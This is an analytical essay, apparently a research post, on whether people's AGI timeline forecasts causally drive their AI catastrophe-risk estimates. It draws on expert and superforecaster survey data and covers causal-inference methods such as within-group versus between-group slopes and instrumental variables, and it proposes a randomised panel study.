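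A bigger problem is that AI Impacts surveyed different people. In 2022 it invited authors from two conferences. In 2023 it invited authors from six venues and offered everyone $50 to take part. In 2024 the team excluded about 470 responses from people it had invited by mistake. These changes matter because views vary within the field. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field. AI Impacts considers the effect of seniority small, but a modest change in who replies could still move a median that is close to jumping to a different value.

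Self-selection can affect a group's average estimate. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), audience members at a public event at Harvard University gave an average answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of ESPAI's basic question before the event. That is three times the average among machine-learning authors in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the wording and answer format and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

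Changes to ESPAI's own wording are a smaller concern, since the main questions stayed nearly the same. But in 2023 AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the survey and added the extinction question with the 100-year limit, so the 2024 figure for all versions combined has no exact equivalent in 2022.

Even if every wave had been a perfect sample of the same field, comparing waves would only compare group averages. The people who moved their dates earlier might not be the people who became more worried. Other changes between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2024, including the release of ChatGPT and much new attention from governments, could also have affected risk estimates directly. Other answers in the 2024 wave don't show a general rise in worry. The share of respondents who wanted much slower AI progress rose from 5% to 9%, but the share with substantial or extreme concern about false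 information fell from 86% to 83%.

### Panels that question the same people again

Following the same people would avoid the problem of changing samples. AI Impacts tried this in 2022 by contacting everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or the one by Zhang and colleagues and asking them the same questions again. The 2016 survey asked for both an HLMI date and the probability of an extremely bad outcome, so some of its respondents may have given both forecasts twice, six years apart. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of whether those who shortened their timelines also raised their risk estimates.

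LEAP is the most promising source of new evidence because the Forecasting Research Institute designed it to survey the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years. The institute asked for AGI dates in April and May 2026 and for catastrophe forecasts a few weeks later, so many panelists probably answered both. Its published summaries don't report a within-group correlation or how individuals' forecasts change together, but the institute could estimate the correlation now by matching each panelist's answers, and measure the changes by repeating both questions later.

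A correlation from those two waves would need careful interpretation because the published forecasts of mass death from AI assume either slow or rapid progress by 2030, which already fixes much of the timeline. If panelists with earlier AGI dates gave higher risk estimates under the same scenario, that would suggest they also think AI is more dangerous at any given pace of progress, but it wouldn't show how much an earlier date adds to their overall risk estimate.

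The Forecasting Research Institute has so far published matched answers only for AI's expected impact by 2040, from 264 experts and superforecasters. Both groups' averages on the impact scale rose between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but individuals moved in both directions, with 15% raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one level. If people's AGI dates and risk estimates changed as much, the panel could provide plenty of evidence about whether the two move together.

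Some of that movement would be noise, which affects changes more than single answers. If a question is equally reliable in both waves and its answers are equally spread out, the reliability of the change between waves is:

reliability of change = (reliability of each answer − correlation between waves) ÷ (1 − correlation between waves)

If a forecast has a reliability of 0.7 and a correlation between waves of 0.5, the change in that forecast has a reliability of only 0.4. If this held for both dates and risk, a true correlation of −0.5 between changes in the two would appear as −0.2. A study would need about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, so a panel the size of LEAP's matched sample would be large enough.

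The questions would also have to measure each person's own belief. An early LEAP question asked panelists what percentage of the panel would hold a given view at the end of 2030. Someone who answers 30% is forecasting other people's opinions, not giving the view a 30% chance of being right. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out. Its 2026 AGI question similarly asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a panelist could change their date because they expect other panelists to be slower to accept it.

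The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week adversarial collaboration also followed individuals, but their risk estimates changed too little to show much about timelines.

### Experiments that could change a timeline

An experiment would be more direct: change some people's timelines at random and see whether their risk estimates follow. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest is in Field's survey, where software randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings:

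- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might be hard to align with human aims
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which focuses on the dangers of other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which served as the comparison because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk

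Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" and "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Afterwards they agreed slightly less that the risks are overstated, but neither this change nor the differences between readings were statistically significant. Field reports average changes and doesn't say whether the people who changed their answer about how far away AGI is also changed their answer about risk. The correlation of 0.33 between the two statements doesn't show this either, because it compares different people.

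The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, two readings would have to differ in effect by about 0.7 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is 40% of the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated, which is a lot to expect from a text that takes less than five minutes to read. Some respondents also rejected what they read, including one who complained of naive extrapolation from a graph. If a reading doesn't convince people that AGI is near, their responses can't show how believing it would affect their views on risk.

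The main problem is that a text like Aschenbrenner's presents AGI as both near and dangerous, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. If reading it changed both forecasts, readers might have become more worried because AGI seemed closer, or because the text gave them separate reasons to fear it. Random assignment would show that the reading caused both changes, but not that the change in timelines caused the change in risk estimates. Comparing readers whose timelines moved with those whose timelines didn't wouldn't help much either, since someone who finds the writer persuasive on dates will probably also find him persuasive on danger.

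Researchers could separate the effects of date and danger by writing four texts, one arguing for each combination of early or late AGI and high or low danger. Comparing early and late texts that make the same case about danger would come closer to isolating the effect of the date. They would need to ask readers for an actual year, since Field's statement about distance also covers whether AGI is worth worrying about. They would also need to check that the arguments about dates hadn't changed readers' views on how hard AI is to control.

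ESPAI already contains a cruder experiment. It randomly assigned the format of the date question, and in 2023 the format moved the typical HLMI date by 17 years. If giving an earlier date makes people report more risk, the group that gave earlier dates should have higher risk estimates. With about 850 people per format, the 2023 data are enough to detect a difference as small as about 0.14 standard deviations, but nobody seems to have published the comparison. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the format may change the date people write down without changing when they expect AI to arrive. A positive result would also be ambiguous, because answering a series of questions in percentages rather than years may itself change how people answer the next question.

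## Which correlation is evidence that one belief causes the other?

None of the correlations is good evidence on its own. The within-group correlation is better evidence than the between-group one because it can't result from something that affects all of a group's members equally, though it could still result from differences in outlook among them. Following the same people over time rules out more alternative explanations. The best evidence would come from giving people randomly assigned information about when AI will arrive and checking whether their risk estimates change.

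### The causal claim

A forecaster's timeline affects their risk estimate if they would report a different risk with a different timeline and their other reasons unchanged. Suppose a forecaster would put the risk at 12% if they expected AGI in 2035, and at 8% if, on the same day, they expected it in 2060. The effect of the earlier date is then 4 percentage points. *These are not the effects you are looking for* (Rohrer and Murayama, 2023) defines causal effects in psychology this way. Nobody can observe such an effect directly, because the forecaster holds only one timeline at a time, so researchers usually have to estimate an average effect over many people instead.

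"Other reasons unchanged" still allows some things to change along with the date. If the forecaster is more worried because AGI in 2035 leaves less time for safety research, that added worry is part of the date's effect. If a paper convinces the forecaster that AGI is near and also that it will be hard to control, worry caused by the second conclusion is not part of that effect.

Timelines may also have no single effect on catastrophe forecasts. Rohrer and Murayama discuss a similar problem with asking whether obesity shortens life. Dieting, exercise and amputation all reduce body weight, but nobody would expect them to have the same effect on lifespan. A forecaster might likewise move their forecast date earlier because chips have become cheaper or because two governments have started a race to build AGI, and the race would probably worry them more. A precise claim about the effect of timelines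 therefore has to include what changed the date.

A correlation between timeline and catastrophe forecasts at any level can combine the effect of expected dates on risk estimates, the effect of worry on expected dates, and the influence of anything that affects both.

### The case for group averages

Group averages have two advantages. They cancel much of the noise in individual answers, which otherwise weakens the correlation, and they cover a wider range of dates. In the XPT, the median dates of AI experts and superforecasters were 14 years apart, whereas the standard deviation among the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 was only about four years.

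The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a method in 1940 that uses the first advantage. As Angrist and Pischke, in *Instrumental Variables in Action*, explain, random error in the explanatory variable flattens the slope of a fitted line. Wald's solution was to divide the data into groups in a way that doesn't depend on the errors, and then compare the groups' averages:

slope = difference in average risk ÷ difference in average date

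Professional groups suit this purpose, since nobody becomes a superforecaster by rounding 2047 up to 2050. The XPT published medians rather than averages, and its risk estimates are so small that a logarithmic scale makes more sense:

slope = ln(3 ÷ 0.38) ÷ (2060 − 2046) = 2.07 ÷ 14 = 0.148 per year

Each earlier year therefore multiplies the risk of extinction by about 1.16 (e^0.148), and ten earlier years multiply it by about 4.4. These estimates are imprecise because only nine AI experts gave a date. If their median had been 2052 instead of 2046, the ten-year multiplier would be 13, and if it had been 2040, the multiplier would be 2.8. The method is also unreliable when groups have similar dates, as the experts and superforecasters of 2026 do, because it divides by the difference between the dates, which is then close to zero.

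Even with the noise cancelled, the slope is causal only if group membership affects risk estimates through timelines alone, and if people didn't end up in their groups for reasons related to how much risk they would report anyway.

Angrist and Pischke describe a case where these conditions are plausible. In 1970 the United States used a lottery of birthdays to decide which young men it could draft for the Vietnam War. Among white men born in 1950, those whose numbers made them eligible earned $436 less on average in 1981 and were 15.9 percentage points more likely to have served. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimated loss of $2,741 a year for each man who served. Since the lottery was random, eligible men shouldn't have differed from the others beforehand, and the two groups' earnings in 1969, before the draw, were almost identical.

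People choose to work in AI safety rather than being randomly assigned to it, and once there they hear arguments about control as well as about timelines. The XPT also provides a rough test of whether dates alone explain the difference in risk estimates. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' probability of extinction was still six times the superforecasters'. If dates alone caused this difference, at a factor of 1.16 per year, the experts would have to expect AGI about 12 years earlier than the superforecasters even under that assumption. That is nearly the whole 14-year gap between their dates without the assumption, and ruling out arrivals after 2070 should have narrowed that gap.

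A second test would compare the two groups' forecasts of a danger unrelated to AI timelines, much as the draft study used earnings from before the lottery. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster put extinction from non-human causes, such as an asteroid, at 0.0043% by 2100. If the AI experts typically gave a much higher figure, something besides timelines would be raising their estimates. If the two groups gave similar figures, the test would be less informative, because the experts could still share a belief that applies only to AI.

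### What people say about their own risk

The grouping estimate also looks too steep compared with the forecast that gave a separate risk for each arrival period. In that forecast, bringing the median date forward by 14 years raised the overall risk only from 50.45% to 54.25%. A risk near 50% can't rise eightfold, so it is fairer to compare odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). The 14-year shift raised the forecaster's odds by a factor of 1.16, about as much as the XPT medians imply for a one-year shift.

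The superforecasters' own answers support the same conclusion. If they adopted the experts' chance of AGI by 2070 but kept their own view of the danger, their median risk estimate would rise by a factor of only about 1.3. The grouping estimate attributes an eightfold gap to dates.

The LEAP experts are an exception, since their median forecast for the risk of mass death by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That is close to the XPT's 5.6-fold gap between groups for a similar event, but the difference between the LEAP scenarios may correspond to a difference in timelines of far more than 14 years.

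People can be wrong about how they would react to a different timeline, so their statements aren't conclusive. But if the steep slope between groups were causal, most people would have to be badly mistaken about their own reasoning.

### The case for comparing colleagues

Subtracting the group's average from each member's date and risk estimate removes the effect of anything that influences all members equally, even if nobody has thought to measure it. Examples include a syllabus everyone has read or a shared habit of giving high probabilities. If members with earlier dates still report more risk, those shared influences can't be the reason. A within-group correlation therefore rules out many explanations that a comparison of group averages can't.

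A correlation within a group could come from other differences between its members. For example, a gloomier general outlook among some of the safety leaders could by itself produce the −0.25 correlation found in that group. Worry about catastrophe could also lead some members to expect AI sooner.

A general outlook that affects both beliefs can distort their correlation, and selection on both beliefs can distort it in the opposite direction. An analyst who finds a correlation near zero therefore can't tell whether timeline forecasts have no effect on catastrophe forecasts or whether selection has masked the effect. The two distortions could also cancel out, leaving a correlation that matches the causal effect only by coincidence.

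Comparing colleagues also discards the large differences in dates between groups. In a group whose members roughly agree, more of the remaining variation is likely to be noise, so the slope will probably be too flat.

### Separate slopes for people and groups

An analyst with individual answers from several groups doesn't have to choose between the two levels. One regression can estimate both slopes:

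risk = constant + w × (own date − group's average date) + b × group's average date + individual variation

Here w is the within-group slope and b is the between-group slope. In 1978 the economist Yair Mundlak proposed an equivalent version that uses a person's own date and their group's average date. In that version, the coefficient on the group average is b − w.

Suppose w is −0.5 and b is −2, in percentage points per year. Someone who expects AGI ten years earlier than their colleagues would typically report 5 points more risk. A group whose average date is ten years earlier than another's would typically report 20 points more. If one person from each group gave the same date, the member of the earlier group would report 15 points more than the other.

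A clear difference between the slopes shows that group averages are a poor guide to individuals. It is tempting to go further and treat w as the causal effect and the rest as the influence of the group, but there are other possible reasons for the difference:

- **Noise.** If only half the variation in dates within each group reflects stable differences, w will be half as steep as it should be. Averaging removes most of this noise from b, so the slopes will differ even if the true relation is the same at both levels.
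- **Curvature.** An extra decade before 2100 matters much more to someone who expects AGI in 2090 than to someone who expects it in 2040. If groups occupy different parts of such a curve, two straight lines can have different slopes although everyone reasons in the same way.
- **Selection.** If beliefs affect who joins, selection can flatten w, or even reverse its sign, while moving the group averages apart.

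Equal slopes wouldn't prove causation either. Gloominess could make people both expect AI sooner and fear it more, producing the same slope between groups as within them. With only five or six groups, b would also be so uncertain that the analyst could easily miss a large difference between the slopes.

### Fast typists and fast typing

Psychologists face the same problem when they measure people repeatedly, with each person taking the place of a group. *Accounting for Within- AND Between-Subject Effects* (2019) illustrates it with typing speed and errors. In its example data, people with a faster average speed make fewer errors (slope −1.6), but the same person makes more errors when typing faster than their own average (slope +1.4).

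Practised typists are both quick and accurate, so faster typists make fewer mistakes, even though each typist makes more mistakes when speeding up. A teacher who looked only at the differences between typists might tell beginners to type faster, which would add to their mistakes.

Forecasts could behave in the same way. AI safety researchers expect AI early and report high risk, so the slope between groups is negative. But a researcher might watch language models improve and conclude that AGI will arrive sooner than expected, and also that training AI on human text makes it easier to control. Their forecast date would then move earlier and their risk estimate would fall. If many researchers changed their minds like this, the within-person slope would be positive, even though safety researchers as a group still expected AI earlier and reported higher risk than other groups.

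The signs of the two correlations alone wouldn't show which one is causal. Someone is more likely to have a heart attack while exercising than while resting, yet people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks. Both relations could be causal, because exertion strains the heart for an hour and strengthens it over several years. A study of forecasters would likewise need to specify the period over which it measures an effect. News that advanced AI may arrive early might alarm someone for a week, while its effect on their considered estimate of catastrophe risk might take months to appear.

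Following individuals over time removes the effect of stable differences between them, such as a gloomy temperament, provided those differences affect answers equally at every survey. It doesn't remove the effect of events that change both beliefs. Rohrer and Murayama use the example of parties, which may make people both more talkative and happier, so people would be happier on talkative days even if talking did nothing for happiness. Similarly, a frightening AI accident could convince a forecaster that AI is both more capable and harder to control than they thought. Checking which belief changed first may not help, because the accident might affect one immediately and the other gradually.

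### A study that could answer the question

A good study would ask the same people the same questions several times over a few years. It would include safety researchers, machine-learning authors, superforecasters, economists and members of the public. Everyone would get one definition of advanced AI, one definition of catastrophe and one answer format. In each round they would give:

- the probability that this AI arrives in each of several periods
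- the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it arrives in each period
- the overall risk of catastrophe from AI by 2100
- the risk from something unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid

LEAP already has much of the structure needed. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month, and the early waves included 68 economists, 119 people working in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. LEAP would also need enough safety researchers to analyse separately.

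Forecasters' timelines probably change enough to study. According to *A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines*, the AI Futures researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

Asking for conditional risks would allow an analyst to split each person's change in overall risk into two parts:

change in risk = sum of (change in arrival probability × average conditional risk) + sum of (change in conditional risk × average arrival probability)

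The sums run over all the arrival periods, and each "average" is the mean of the person's answers before and after the change. Suppose someone at first gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2040 and an 80% chance of a later arrival, with conditional risks of 30% and 10%. Their overall risk is 14%. A year later they give a 60% chance of arrival by 2040 and conditional risks of 35% and 15%, for an overall risk of 27%. Of the 13-point increase, 8 points come from expecting AGI earlier and 5 from assigning a higher risk to each arrival period. This calculation would show whether risk estimates rise mainly in the part that dates could explain, but it wouldn't establish causation, because the same news might have changed both sets of numbers.

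Randomisation would be the most important addition. Neubauer, Koval and colleagues (2025), in *Experiments in Daily Life*, discuss building randomised interventions into studies that measure the same people many times. If researchers randomly gave forecasters evidence for either an early or a late date, with the same account of the danger, Wald's formula would apply to groups that otherwise differ only by chance. If the group given the early evidence forecast dates four years earlier than the other group, and risk 2 points higher, the estimated effect would be half a point for each year earlier.

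The formula still assumes that the evidence affects risk estimates only through dates, which researchers could check in several ways. If it holds, the evidence shouldn't change anyone's estimate of asteroid risk. It also shouldn't change the AI risk estimates of people who already knew the evidence and so had no reason to change their dates. Angrist and Pischke describe a similar check with men born in 1953, who were in a draft lottery but were never drafted. These men's lottery numbers had no significant relation to their earnings, which supports the idea that the numbers affected older men's earnings through military service. Researchers could also compare different kinds of evidence, such as articles about chip supply and articles about research progress. If both moved dates by five years but only one changed risk estimates, those estimates would depend more on why people changed their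 dates than on the dates themselves.

Risk estimates can change quickly, at least among newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared 89 people's answers before and after a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while among self-described experts, 20% lowered theirs and none raised them. The study had no comparison group, and the event presented the case that AI is dangerous, so the results don't show how a change in timelines alone would affect risk estimates. But they suggest that a study made up mostly of experts might find little change even if newcomers respond strongly.

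Asking people before and after they see the evidence would also let the study use far fewer people. If risk estimates varied as much as they did among the safety leaders, a study that surveyed each person once would need about 4,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Surveying each person twice would reduce that to about 900 if the two answers correlated at 0.9.

Some participants should receive evidence about danger instead of dates, to test whether worry changes timelines. The main explanations predict different results:

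| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Earlier dates raise risk estimates | Evidence for an early date raises risk estimates, but only among people whose dates move |
| Worry makes people expect AI sooner | Evidence about danger brings dates forward, while evidence about dates leaves risk estimates unchanged |
| A general outlook affects both answers | Evidence about dates leaves risk estimates unchanged, and people who give high AI risks also give high risks for asteroids |
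| The field attracts people who hold both beliefs | New members already differ from other people when they join, and change little afterwards |
| Members learn both beliefs from colleagues | New members start out like other people, then move towards the group's dates and risk estimates |

Several of these could be true together. The average effect might also be near zero because people react in opposite ways that cancel out, since some think early AI would be safer. Researchers could detect this by giving each person evidence for early and late dates at different times, in random order.

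Even if people's forecast AI timelines clearly affect their risk estimates, that effect might not explain why the groups differ. Neubauer and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether causal effects within people carry over to differences between people.
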